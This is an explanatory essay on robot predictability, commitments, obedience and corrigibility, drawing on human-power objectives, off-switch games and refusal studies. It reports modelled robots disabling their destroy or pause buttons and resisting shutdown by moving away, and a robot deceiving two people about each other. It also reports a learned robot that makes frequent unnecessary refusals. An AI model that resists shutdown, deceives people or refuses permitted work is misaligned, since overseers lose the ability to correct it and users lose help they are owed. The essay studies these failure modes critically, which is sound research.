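A commitment is a binding restriction that a robot places on its own later behaviour and that the person knows about. Labelling a button "tea" is a commitment if the robot can then respond to that button only by bringing tea. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), the robot's model of the person gives it a reason to make such commitments.

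The robot assumes that Marta plans cautiously. For each goal and each action open to her, she expects the robot's next move to be the worst one for that goal among those it has not ruled out. Her rating of the action is therefore a minimum over the robot's remaining options. A commitment removes some of those options, and a minimum over fewer options can only stay the same or rise. Some of her actions may then look better to her than others, so she can choose between them. The same reasoning applies to every goal she might have, so the robot can gain from committing without knowing what she wants.

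Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption for the incentive it creates rather than its realism. The robot uses the assumption only to predict how Marta will act. It calculates her power by combining that prediction with what it actually plans to do.

They illustrate the effect with a small game, which can be retold with tea and glasses. The robot has two buttons. It can bring the tea or the glasses at once, label the buttons, or leave them blank and wait for her to press one. With ζ = 2 and no discounting, the options compare as follows:

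- If the robot brings tea at once, one goal is certain and the other impossible, so her power is 0 bits.
- If it leaves the buttons blank, each press could bring the wrong thing in the worst case. Both buttons look equally useless, so she presses at random. Even if the robot has a fixed plan for each button, she gets what she wants half the time, and her power is log₂(0.5² + 0.5²) = −1 bit.
- If it labels the buttons and she presses the right one, both goals are certain, and her power is log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

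A consistent response that Marta does not know about therefore scores worst, although its channel capacity is 1 bit. The game allows only one press, which rules out the learning that Salge and Polani rely on. In a real home she would probably learn what the blank buttons do within a day, and labels would matter most for visitors and for functions that she rarely uses or that are risky to try.

The benefit also depends on how well she manages without the robot. Suppose she is unsteady and succeeds only 60 per cent of the time when she tries to fetch either the tea or the glasses herself. Her power is then log₂(0.6² + 0.6²) = log₂ 0.72, or about −0.47 bits. Once the robot has committed to what each button does, her power rises to 1 bit, a gain of nearly one and a half bits. If she presses the wrong button one time in ten, her power with the commitment is log₂ 1.62, or about 0.70 bits.

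These figures depend on a judgement that Marta might not share. Being able to get either thing 60 per cent of the time is worth −0.47 bits, which counts as less power than the 0 bits she has with a robot that always brings tea, whatever she wants. With an exponent of 2, two equally likely goals are worth more than one certain goal only if she attains each of them more than about 71 per cent of the time. The robot therefore labels its buttons only if its model predicts that she will press the right one more often than that. Otherwise, it gets a higher score by bringing tea without asking. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge the general condition that the robot must consider the person rational enough to use the information. With an exponent close to 1, labels would be worthwhile for almost anyone who does better than guessing.

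### The general result and its limits

The 2026 paper replaces the cautious planner with a person who has beliefs about the robot. Its proposition on commitments assumes that:

- the robot can bindingly commit at the start to any pure policy, meaning a rule that fixes one definite action for every situation;
- there is one person, who is perfectly rational and thinks that any action the robot has not ruled out has some chance of happening;
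- the person's possible goals do not include whether the robot makes a commitment;
- the robot always takes the action that scores highest on long-term human power.

Heitzig and Potham conclude that, under these assumptions, committing the robot to the policy it would have followed anyway is at least as good as any alternative, and usually strictly better.

The proof compares two futures, one with the commitment and one without. The robot behaves identically in both, so if Marta also behaved identically, she would attain each goal with the same probability. But the commitment makes her beliefs about the robot correct, and a rational person with correct beliefs does at least as well as one who is guessing. She does strictly better whenever her best action depends on what the robot will do.

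This shows that committing to the policy is at least as good as making no commitment, but not that the policy is the best one to commit to. In the game with the buttons, a different commitment is better. While the buttons are blank and Marta presses at random, the robot's best policy is to bring tea whatever she presses, which gives her 0 bits. Committing to that policy would leave her at 0 bits, but committing to a different response for each button would give her 1 bit. The example suggests that useful commitments are the ones that make the robot responsive to her.

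The proposition also rests on demanding assumptions. It assumes a robot that always maximises the score, but Heitzig and Potham advise against building one, in case the measure misses some important aspect of power. They recommend a robot that takes higher-scoring actions more often than lower-scoring ones, which would sometimes fail to commit. The proposition also assumes that the commitment binds the robot and that Marta knows this. If she has once pressed "tea" and received soup, she has good reason to doubt the label.

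A robot also could not explain a complicated policy in full. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that has a limited number of buttons and can label each with one policy. They suggest sorting the person's possible goals into as many groups as there are buttons. The robot finds the best policy for each group, moves each goal to the group whose policy serves it best, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Marta's buttons might then be labelled "drinks", "things from the bedroom" and "keep out of the way". The method does not address whether she would understand the labels.

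### Asking for confirmation

Because goal-based power allows for mistakes, it can also give the robot a reason to check an order before carrying it out. In the 2026 model, Marta wants one of two things. She gives an order, the robot asks her to confirm it a fixed number of times, and if any answer differs from the order they start again. She makes a mistake with probability ε each time she speaks. If *k* is the number of times she has to state her choice, including the original order, she attains her goal with discounted probability

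*C* = γ^*k* *p* / (1 − γ^*k* *q*)

where *p* = (1 − ε)^*k* is the chance that she is right every time and *q* = 1 − *p* − ε^*k* is the chance that her answers conflict.

With an error rate of 10 per cent and a discount factor of 0.99, an order alone gives a *C* of 0.891. With one confirmation, she is right both times in 81 per cent of rounds and wrong both times in only 1 per cent. The other 18 per cent start again. This raises *C* to 0.964. A second confirmation prevents a few more errors but takes more time, so *C* falls to 0.958 and one confirmation is best.

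The 2025 paper says that the robot will "ask back twice" for the same error rate and discount factor. Its formula gives values of 0.984 for one confirmation and 0.988 for two, but it does not discount the first round of questions, which understates the downside of the extra question. The 2026 version counts that delay and gives the more consistent answer.

The result depends heavily on patience. With a discount factor of 0.9, an order alone gives 0.81 and one confirmation gives 0.77, so the robot should obey at once. The robot should not always ask more questions when a person makes more mistakes, because someone who errs very often will also fail to confirm correct orders. Heitzig and Potham contrast this robot with one that maximises channel capacity, which would not allow for mistakes and so would have no reason to ask.

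The model assumes that Marta's mistakes are independent slips. But if she says "tea" because she has forgotten that the doctor told her to avoid caffeine, or because she mistakes one button for another, she is likely to give the same wrong answer when asked to confirm. Confirmation then takes time and prevents few errors. The calculation also assumes that the robot considers only her present power. A robot that also considers her future power has a further reason to wait before an irreversible action, because waiting keeps the choice open to her for longer.

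### How many options to offer

A robot that maximised channel capacity would offer Marta as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham's robot would stop at some point, because people make more mistakes with longer menus. They model this with a parameter β, which is 0 for someone who chooses at random and grows as choices become more accurate. If exactly one of *k* options fits her goal, she picks it with probability

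*e*^β / (*e*^β + *k* − 1)

Her power is highest when *k*, the number of options on the menu, is about (*e*^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). For example, β = 3 means she chooses correctly between two options 95 per cent of the time. With that β and ζ = 2, the best menu has 19 options.

With the optimal menu of 19 options, she would pick the right one only 53 per cent of the time. With ten, she would be right 69 per cent of the time, but her calculated power would be slightly lower, at 2.25 bits instead of 2.40. The measure favours reliability only weakly at this exponent, since she would be right only a little more than half the time unless the optimal menu is very short. Raising the exponent to 3 roughly halves the length of the menu. The theory therefore supports the general claim that a robot should limit the number of options, but the recommended number depends on a parameter that Heitzig and Potham chose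 mainly for its mathematical properties.

### Pausing, destroying and misleading

The theory also predicts some less welcome behaviour. In one model, the robot has a pause button and a button that destroys it, and it can disable either. Leaving a button enabled increases Marta's power, because she can then also decide whether the robot runs. But pressing it takes away the robot's help, temporarily if she pauses the robot and permanently if she destroys it. Heitzig and Potham find that the robot disables the destroy button for most parameter values. It leaves the pause button enabled unless it expects her to press the buttons often or she relies heavily on the robot.

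In the numerical example, the person's power is 100 with the robot's help and 90 without it, on the model's scale, and the discount factor is 0.99. The robot allows pausing only if it expects to be paused in fewer than about one step in eleven. If the person's power without the robot is 49, the same formula lowers the limit to about one step in a hundred. The 2025 paper was more reassuring. In it, a robot paused in one step in a hundred would disable both buttons only if the person's power without the robot was about 1, but the later formula does not support that figure.

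The people who depend on the robot most would therefore find it hardest to pause. Marta, who cannot easily fetch things herself, depends on it more than her grandson does. A robot that overestimated its own usefulness would also disable the button too readily. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot plan for a small chance that it will break down or start to reduce people's power. This should discourage it from making people too dependent on it.

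The robot might also mislead people about one another. Heitzig and Potham give an example with two people, who could be Marta's daughter and grandson. Each has a single goal and can choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each has a 3/4 chance of attaining their goal. If only one cooperates, that person has a 1/3 chance and the other is certain to succeed. If neither cooperates, each has a 1/6 chance.

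When each person correctly predicts what the other will do, one cooperates and the other takes advantage and is certain to succeed. If the robot can make each believe that the other will not cooperate, both will cooperate, because they expect a 1/3 chance of success from cooperating and only 1/6 otherwise. Each then actually has a 3/4 chance. The robot's objective gives extra weight to the person with less power, so it favours the deception, even though the person who would have been certain to succeed is worse off.

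This is in tension with the result on commitments. The robot has a reason to be open about its own behaviour, because a person with correct beliefs about it can plan better. But when several people interact, correct beliefs about one another can leave them worse off by the robot's measure, and the robot then has no incentive to inform them. Heitzig and Potham propose a penalty for any gap between what people believe about one another and what the robot predicts. They also write that it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase total human power.

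### Power for one person at another's cost

To combine the power of several people, the 2026 paper uses the following total:

Total = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × each person's power)

The larger ξ is, the more weight the least powerful people receive. With ξ = 1, if one person drops from 1 bit to 0 and so loses their last choice between two things, no gain to one other person who had 1 bit can offset the loss. Gains to two others can offset it if each rises from 1 bit to more than 2. A higher ξ prevents gains to larger groups from offsetting one person's loss.

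In simulations by Yang and colleagues, helping a user often reduced a bystander's empowerment, which is why the combined measure matters. The most striking results came when the assistant could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. An assistant that inferred the user's goal and acted on it reduced the bystander's empowerment in 96 per cent of layouts. One that maximised the user's empowerment without inferring a goal reduced it in 27 per cent.

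Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant that inferred goals treated the bystander's movements as interference, which it could remove by freezing the bystander. The other assistant already allowed for a bystander who moved at random. But an assistant that did not infer goals could still do harm. When it could only push boxes, it sometimes pushed them towards the place the bystander wanted to reach, then stood on that spot for the rest of the run.

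Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 of 110 layouts, an assistant serving only the user had reduced the bystander's empowerment. The combined objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those cases and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. The sum gave both people equal weight, whereas Heitzig and Potham's formula favours whoever has less power, so the result is weak evidence about their formula. Still, it suggests that protecting Marta's grandson from her robot would leave her with less help from it.

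### Tests in simulation and with programmers

The results on commitments, confirmation, menus and buttons come from toy models that Heitzig and Potham solved on paper or numerically. Their 2025 paper also describes one learning experiment, in which a simulated robot shared a small grid with a simulated person whose way was blocked by a locked door. The robot treated every open cell as a place the person might want to reach. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour without a specified goal, at least on a small grid. The experiment did not test commitments, since the task was about opening a path, and it had no human participants. Heitzig and Potham plan a companion paper on larger-scale calculation and empirical tests.

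The closest evidence from people concerns software that suggests code as a programmer types. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) builds on a 2024 method by Myers and colleagues for helping people without inferring their goals. Earlier methods of this kind had mostly run in simple grid environments and video games.

Ellis and colleagues took existing programs, cut each at a random point, and used a language model to judge how predictable the text after the cut was. They trained the assistant to suggest the longest continuation that was still predictable and then stop. They reasoned that predictable text reflects few real choices by the programmer, so the assistant can write it and leave the next decision to the programmer.

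Eighteen people each worked on a Python problem, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, one trained and the other untrained with a limit on the length of its suggestions. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which assistant was in use. Fourteen participants said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. Participants accepted 8.08 per cent of its suggestions, against 6.18 per cent for the other, and later deleted less of the text they had accepted from it. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, but that result could easily be due to chance.

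The trained assistant's suggestions were also fewer and about half as long, so participants may simply have liked being interrupted less. Brevity probably does not explain everything, because in separate tests with a simulated programmer, the trained assistant led to more correct programs than versions limited to even shorter suggestions.

The study measured preference and use, not whether participants could bring about more of the outcomes they wanted. Ellis and colleagues also trained the assistant to predict the programmer, whereas the argument for commitments is about whether a person can predict the robot. An assistant that stops at each decision may also become easier to anticipate, but the researchers did not ask participants to predict what it would do.

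## Theory: how predictability differs from obedience and what it adds to corrigibility

### Four combinations

When Marta's robot labels its buttons, she knows what each press will do, but the labels may not cover everything she wants to order. A robot can be predictable without being obedient, and obedient without being predictable. Hers could behave in any of four ways:

- It is predictable and obedient. She says "tea", and it brings tea to her chair by the usual route.
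- It is predictable but refuses some orders by a rule she knows. It will not carry a hot drink while the cat is in the hall, however often she asks. A guide dog that will not step into traffic does much the same.
- It is obedient, but by means nobody foresaw. She tells it to clear the hall before her grandson arrives, and it shuts her walking frame in the bathroom.
- It is neither. Sometimes it fetches what she asked for, sometimes it fetches something else, and sometimes it goes back to its charger, and she can find no pattern.

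The walking frame example shows why obedience alone does not give her control. An order specifies a result but not how to achieve it, so the robot can follow the order exactly and still leave her unable to get up.

The channel capacity in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* depends on how consistently the robot responds to a person's signals, whether or not it obeys them. If a person signals left or right, a robot that goes the wrong way one time in ten provides 0.53 bits, and so does one that goes the wrong way nine times in ten. A robot that always does the opposite provides the full 1 bit, while one that obeys at random half the time provides 0 bits.

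Four words can be paired with four places in 24 fixed ways. In one of these, the robot always goes where the user says, and in nine it always goes to the wrong place, but all 24 provide 2 bits of information.

People can learn to use reversed controls, as dinghy sailors do when they push the tiller left to turn right. Marta could say "left" when she wanted the robot on the right, and her goal-based power would also be 1 bit. But if she believed the robot obeyed her, she would attain neither goal, and the sum in Heitzig and Potham's formula would fall to zero, its minimum.

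Her grandson, on his first visit, has had no time to learn that "stop" means "go", so he may shout "stop" when the robot is about to run over the cat's tail. Strangers will assume that a word has its ordinary meaning, so obeying ordinary meanings is one way for a robot to be predictable to people who have never met it.

### Refusing a known order and refusing at random

Now suppose that the robot refuses some of the four orders, and that refusing means standing still. Assume that only the four places count as goals, that Marta makes no mistakes, and that there is no discounting. The two measures then compare as follows:

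| How the robot responds | Channel capacity in bits | Goal-based power in bits (ζ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys all four orders | 2 | 2 |
| Always refuses one known order | 2 | 1.58 |
| Refuses a quarter of all orders at random | 1.5 | 1.17 |

If the robot always refuses to go to the kitchen, it still has four distinguishable responses, because only the kitchen order makes it stand still. The capacity therefore stays at 2 bits, but Marta can attain only three of her four goals, so her goal-based power is log₂ 3. If the robot instead refuses a quarter of her orders at random, the capacity falls to 1.5 bits. She then attains each goal with probability 0.75, so her power is log₂(4 × 0.75²), or log₂ 2.25.

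If she gives the four orders equally often, both robots refuse a quarter of them, but the random refusals reduce her goal-based power by twice as much, 0.83 bits compared with 0.42. The factor of two is the exponent ζ. Refusing a known share *f* of her goals reduces her power by −log₂(1 − *f*) bits, and refusing the same share of orders at random reduces it by ζ times as much. If ζ were close to 1, the two losses would be nearly equal. The example therefore reflects Heitzig and Potham's choice to penalise unreliability and is not independent evidence that unreliable refusals are worse.

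The scores also depend on which goals are counted. Heitzig and Potham require every state of the world to belong to at least one possible goal, so Marta might also want the robot to stand still. The robot known to refuse the kitchen would then score 2 bits on both measures, because she could keep it still by ordering it there. This score doesn't reflect her loss of the kitchen, since she could presumably have kept the robot still by saying nothing. If silence counts as a fifth signal, the obedient robot provides 2.32 bits on both measures and the one that refuses the kitchen provides 2. Random refusals leave her with a capacity of 1.53 bits and a power of 1.70.

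In the table, she also gets only one attempt. If the robot refuses at random and she can ask again, she succeeds within two attempts 94 per cent of the time. If we ignore the delay, her power rises to 1.81 bits, more than she has with the known refusal. But a robot that refuses to carry hot oil past the cat and then does so when she asks again does not prevent the hazard. Designers want the robot to refuse because of a hazard, and to keep refusing when she repeats the order.

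The table also doesn't show what she gains from knowing the rule, which helps her only if she has an alternative when the robot refuses. With the robot that never goes to the kitchen, her power is 1.58 bits whether or not she knows the rule, because she has no other way to get what she wants there. Suppose instead that she can fetch things from the kitchen herself 60 per cent of the time, but only if she doesn't wait for the robot first. If she knows the rule, she goes herself and her power is log₂(3 + 0.6²), or 1.75 bits; otherwise she waits, and it stays at 1.58.

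Finally, all four errands count equally, so a robot that refuses to fetch her heart tablets scores the same as one that refuses to fetch the newspaper. Neither measure in this example accounts for accidents that a refusal prevents.

### Reasons for a robot to refuse

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue mathematically against robots that carry out every order. They give the example of a self-driving car, which should defer to an owner who tries to take over because it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

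In their model, a person and a robot share the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. Researchers call this kind of set-up an assistance game. At each step she gives an order, and the robot uses all her orders so far to estimate her preferences and decide what to do. Obedience is the probability that the robot follows the order. Its "autonomy advantage" is the extra reward that it can expect by using its own judgement:

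Δ = expected value of (reward from the robot's choice − reward from the order)

A robot that always obeys has a Δ of zero. The best possible robot takes the action with the highest expected reward, given what the person's orders have revealed about her preferences. Following the order is always one of its options, so on average it does at least as well as the obedient robot. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake. As it learns her preferences, it comes to obey only the orders that are best for her. If she makes more mistakes, its advantage over the obedient robot is eventually larger, but it learns more slowly because her orders are weaker evidence of what she wants.

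The argument depends on the robot having a complete list of what the person might care about. In simulations with ten relevant features, robots that lacked some of them obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the robot that always obeyed.

Suppose Marta's robot chooses cups by a weighted sum of their mass and distance. If one cup is exactly halfway between two others in both mass and distance, no weighting makes it the single best choice. The robot would conclude that she must want one of the others, however often she asked for the middle one. She may want the middle cup because her sister gave it to her, a reason the robot's model cannot represent.

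Milli and colleagues propose a check for this problem. The robot first obeys every order for a limited period, which lasted ten orders in their simulations. For each order, it checks whether it would have obeyed if it had estimated the person's preferences from that order alone. With the estimation method they recommend, the answer should nearly always be yes. If it often isn't, the robot's model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually judge which orders to follow but should err on the side of obedience for now.

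Roboticists have also considered how a robot should decide when to refuse an order. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *"Sorry, I can't do that"*, describe a robot that checks, before it acts, whether it knows how to do the task, whether it can do it now, whether the speaker has the authority to give the order, and whether the action would violate a norm. If a check fails, the robot can give that as its reason for refusing, and the person can then correct the problem or dispute the reason.

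Trainers teach guide dogs "intelligent disobedience", which means refusing an unsafe command or even insisting on a different course. In *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge*, Mirsky and Stone (2021) propose building a robot that can do a guide dog's job, to find out what care robots in general would need before they could disobey well.

There is some evidence that people approve of such refusals. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, gave 54 participants, mostly young adults in Ukraine, ten short written scenarios in which someone asks a robot to do something clearly risky. In one, a supervisor tells it to lift a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot either complied, refused out of concern that someone might get hurt, or refused and offered a safer alternative, such as fetching a dolly. Participants rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 7, giving it 2.84 when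 it complied, 6.11 when it expressed concern and 6.20 when it offered an alternative.

Every request in the study was dangerous, so participants had good reason to expect and welcome a refusal. The ratings do not show how people would react if the robot refused a harmless order, or if they had relied on it to comply. Participants also only read about the robot and did not have to finish the job without its help.

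### When people cannot foresee the refusal

The model of Milli and colleagues leaves out some of the harm a refusal can do. In the simplified version they analyse, each situation is independent of the one before, and the person's orders depend only on the situation and her preferences. She never plans around what the robot will do, so a refusal cannot upset her plans. In real life, Marta might invite a neighbour for tea because she expects the robot to carry the pot. If the robot then refuses because the pot is too hot, its choice may be right for that moment and still leave her worse off than if she had known the day before that it would refuse.

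A guide dog's handler knows the rule that the dog won't step into traffic, but he can't see the cars, so he can't predict when the dog will next refuse. The rule still helps him interpret a refusal. When the dog stops at the kerb, he can infer that traffic is probably coming, which he couldn't do if the dog refused at random.

Channel capacity does not measure this benefit. Suppose a hazard blocks all four of Marta's orders a quarter of the time. If she can see the hazard, she has 2 bits of influence three quarters of the time and none otherwise, which averages 1.5 bits. If she can't see it, the refusals look random to her, and the capacity is again 1.5 bits. But when she can see the hazard, such as the cat in the hall, she can move the cat, drink her tea in the kitchen, or wait before calling the robot.

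A refusal is harder for Marta to anticipate when it depends on something inside the robot. The robot in Milli and colleagues' model overrides orders based on an estimate of its user's preferences. The user never sees this estimate, and it changes with every order, so the robot may follow an order in its first week and override the same order in its third. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to behave similarly, though they offer no formal analysis of this case. It would give a person something she could harm herself with only if it predicted that she most probably wouldn't, and it would be even more reluctant if she could use it to harm others. Marta's robot might therefore bring her the bread knife on Monday and refuse on Tuesday because its model of her had changed.

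They also suggest a limit based on human power for a robot that otherwise assists one person. The robot would reject any action expected to leave people with less long-term power than they would have if their present level continued. This rule is precise, but it would not help Marta predict the robot, because she could not work out in her head which errands it forbids.

Kuzmenko and Shvai built a simulation for training robots to refuse commands. In it, a robot that obeyed everything caused harm on 70 per cent of risky commands. A robot that refused whenever its estimate of the risk passed a fixed threshold caused harm on 26 per cent. It refused about 11 times per episode, and 91 per cent of those refusals were justified. A robot that learned when to refuse caused harm on only 0.5 per cent of risky commands, but it refused about 19 times per episode, and only 78 per cent of its refusals were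 justified. It therefore made roughly four unnecessary refusals per episode, compared with one for the fixed-threshold robot.

Whether a refusal counts as justified in this simulation depends partly on the simulated person's trust and mood. The same order at the same level of risk could therefore call for a refusal on one occasion and not on another, and a real user would struggle to see why. The simulated person trusted the learned robot far more than the robot with the fixed threshold (0.98 against 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1). However, the formula for trust only counts safe outcomes and explanations, which raise it, and accidents, which lower it. It has no penalty for an unnecessary or surprising refusal, so the simulation cannot show how unforeseen refusals would affect trust.

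A robot could reduce this drawback by committing in advance to when it will refuse as well as to what it will do. The label on Marta's button might read "tea, unless the cat is in the hall". This would give up some of the flexibility that Milli and colleagues value, because the robot would refuse even when the cat was asleep in a corner. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the rule is wrong and how much Marta's plans depend on it.

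### What corrigibility requires

Refusing an everyday order is different from resisting correction. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the term corrigibility to AI safety in *Corrigibility* (2015). They call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. By default, a rational agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist such an intervention, because it will not reach the goal if someone switches it off or gives it a different one.

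They require the system to stop on command, to avoid deceiving or manipulating the people who oversee it, and to make any new systems it builds corrigible too. They examined several ways of writing an agent's goals so that it would shut down when someone pressed a button but would not try to prevent or cause the press. None met all their requirements.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) examines why a robot might have an incentive to leave its off switch alone. The robot in the model is uncertain about what a person wants. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

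Suppose Marta's robot is about to vacuum. It thinks there is an even chance that this is worth 2 to her, because the floor is dirty, or −1, because her grandson is asleep. The expected values are:

- If it vacuums at once: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5
- If it switches itself off: 0
- If it waits, and she stops it only when her grandson is asleep: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1

Waiting is best because the robot learns something new from her decision. The advantage shrinks if she makes mistakes. If she decides wrongly with probability ε, waiting is worth 1 − 1.5ε, so the robot should wait only if she is wrong less than a third of the time.

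The advantage of waiting also shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 90 per cent sure that she wants the floor cleaned, vacuuming at once is worth 1.7 and waiting is worth 1.8 − 1.9ε, so it should wait only if she errs less than about one time in nineteen. If it is certain, it gains nothing by waiting, even if she never errs. Milli and colleagues summarise the result as a trade-off between the robot's uncertainty about the person's preferences and her rationality.

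This gives the robot a reason to accept correction, but Marta cannot rely on it. Whether the robot lets her decide to switch it off depends on how confident it is and how good it estimates her judgement to be, and she can observe neither. The robot has the least reason to wait for her when it has confidently misunderstood her, which is also when she most needs to be able to switch it off.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a version of corrigibility that they call shutdown instructability. It requires an agent to follow a person's shutdown instructions and not to influence that person inappropriately. Without the second condition, a robot could obey every command to stop but prevent people from giving one, for instance by telling Marta's daughter that all was well when it had just scorched the kitchen table.

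Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose making corrigibility the overriding aim of a system, so that the system tries to keep designated people able to guide and correct it instead of weighing correction against other goals. Heitzig and Potham take the opposite approach and want corrigibility to follow from an objective about human power, so that designers do not have to add it separately. But corrigibility derived this way has whatever exceptions the objective implies, and their robot disables its destroy button for most parameter values.

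### Resisting correction predictably

People can plan how to correct a robot only if they know how it will respond to the command to stop. For example, the robot may be carrying soup towards Marta's chair when her grandson sits down on the floor in its way. On hearing "stop", it might freeze with the tray level, put the tray down where it is, or cut power to its arm and spill the soup. It accepts the command in each case, but Marta's daughter can decide whether to say "stop" or pull the boy aside only if she knows which of these the robot will do.

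The same applies to changing the robot's rules. If her daughter tells it to keep away from the stove, the daughter needs to know whether it will still fetch the kettle beside the stove. Predictability helps her choose a correction that has the effect she wants.

However, a robot can also resist correction predictably. Suppose it rolls into the next room whenever someone reaches for its off switch. Marta can foresee this perfectly, and can even reach for the switch when she wants the robot out of the way. By Salge and Polani's calculation, this response adds to her influence over where the robot is, even though nobody can switch it off.

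Knowing how a robot resists can still help the people responsible for it. If it moves away only when it sees a hand near the switch, Marta's daughter can wait until it is facing the wall, or unplug its charger and let the battery run down. But if the robot detects and blocks every attempt, she can predict only that she will fail.

A good record of stopping is also limited evidence of corrigibility. If the robot has stopped 999 times out of 1,000 during ordinary errands, Marta can be confident that it will stop during the next one. But she can infer little about what it will do when her daughter comes to replace its software, because it may never have faced that situation. Corrigibility concerns what the robot does when it has a reason to resist, and it may have had such a reason on few or none of those thousand occasions. The robot in the off-switch game could build up the same record while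 it was unsure of Marta's wishes, then stop deferring once it became confident about them.

A commitment that binds the robot may also prevent its owners from correcting it. Suppose the robot has committed to bringing tea whenever Marta presses the tea button, and her daughter then learns that tea interferes with Marta's medicine. If nobody can undo the commitment, the robot will keep bringing tea.

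Heitzig and Potham's result does not rule out a commitment with an exception for correction. The robot would bring Marta tea when she pressed the button unless her daughter had changed the rule. This keeps the robot corrigible, but it weakens the promise to Marta because what the button does now also depends on her daughter. If her daughter changes the rule on Sunday and nobody tells Marta, her well-founded prediction will be wrong on Monday. A robot that accepts corrections from one person therefore has to tell its other users about them, or each correction will make it less predictable to them.

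### Rules and judgement in two developers' documents

Companies that develop large language models face a similar choice between fixed rules and case-by-case judgement. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies mainly on judgement. It acknowledges that rules are more transparent and predictable and make a model harder to manipulate, but argues that they can lead to bad results in situations their authors did not anticipate. It reserves absolute prohibitions for a short list of extreme cases. Claude may decline a task as a conscientious objector, but it should not use deception or sabotage to resist legitimate attempts to stop or retrain it.

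The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec give more prominence to a ranking of instructions. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. Developers and users cannot override the highest rules, but they can change many of the defaults. Someone who knows the ranking can often predict whose instruction the model will follow when two conflict. The ranking is less useful for predicting how the model will interpret an instruction, because under the Spec the model is supposed to follow the spirit as well as the letter.

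Both documents allow a model to refuse some requests, and Anthropic's is explicit that this does not entitle the model to resist being stopped. The documents describe what the developers intend, so they cannot show how well users can predict what the models do. Prediction is probably hardest when no firm rule covers a request and the outcome depends on the model's judgement.

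## Experiments on predictable robot motion and plans

### What an observer expects

A robot's movement is easier to study than a language model's judgement, because an experimenter can show people part of a path and ask them to predict what comes next. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa proposed a model of how people make these predictions in 2013. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) sets out the full model and uses it to plan a robot hand's movements.

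The model gives every path a cost *C*, such as its length, and assumes that people expect a robot to be efficient. Someone who knows the goal therefore expects the cheapest path to it. A slightly longer path surprises them a little and a much longer one a lot:

Predictability of a path = *e*^(−*C*)

Someone who does not know the goal has to reason the other way. They consider each possible goal and how far out of its way the robot would have gone if it were heading there. The probability of a goal *G*, given the path so far, is proportional to

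*P*(*G*) × *e*^(−*D*)

where *P*(*G*) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand and *D* is the detour. The detour is the cost so far, plus the cheapest way on to *G*, minus the cheapest path from the start to *G*.

Suppose Marta's robot is reaching for one of two cups. Both are 40 centimetres in front of its hand, one 5 centimetres to the left and the other 5 centimetres to the right. The robot's target is the right-hand cup, but Marta starts out thinking either is equally likely, and she judges paths by their length in centimetres. If the hand heads straight for its target, then after 10 centimetres of forward movement it is 30.2 centimetres from the right-hand cup and 30.6 from the left-hand one. The path so far would be a detour of only 0.4 centimetres if the target were the left-hand cup, so the right-hand cup is 60 per cent likely.

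The hand could instead swing 6 centimetres to the right over the same forward distance. It would then be 30.0 centimetres from the right-hand cup and 32.0 from the other, which makes the right one 87 per cent likely. But the whole path is 1.4 centimetres longer, so its predictability score is only about a quarter of the straight path's. (The exact percentages depend on how strongly Marta expects efficiency, which in this example means how much each extra centimetre counts.)

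The legibility score of a path is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal during the movement, with more weight on the early part. To plan a legible movement, a computer starts with the most efficient path and keeps adjusting it to raise this score. These adjustments bend the path away from the other object, even though nobody explicitly programmed this exaggeration.

Exaggeration has drawbacks that do not appear in the two-cup example. With three objects in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, because a bend to either side would suggest the object on that side. A legible path can also pass closer to an obstacle than people expect, so Marta might see the hand swing towards a vase. Dragan shows in her doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, that a sideways exaggeration that is clear from across the table may not be clear to someone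 beside the robot.

### Testing the model with videos

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to test whether the two properties conflict. Participants watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects that were close together, along either a direct path or an exaggerated one.

Participants who knew the goal drew the path they expected, watched a video and rated from 1 to 7 how well the two matched. On average they rated the direct path 0.8 points higher than the exaggerated one. The other participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. On a score that combined speed and accuracy, the exaggerated path averaged 6.75 and the direct path 5.73, while random guessing would have given 2.5. Both effects were small, each explaining about 2 per cent of the variation.

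The direct path matched expectations better for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. (For the human, the article prints a p-value of 0.28, which would not be significant and is probably a misprint for 0.028.) Many participants had drawn curved paths for HERB, so Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people what they expected and why. All five gave different answers. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object if it went straight, another expected HERB to move one joint at a time, and a third expected it to grasp the bottle from above.

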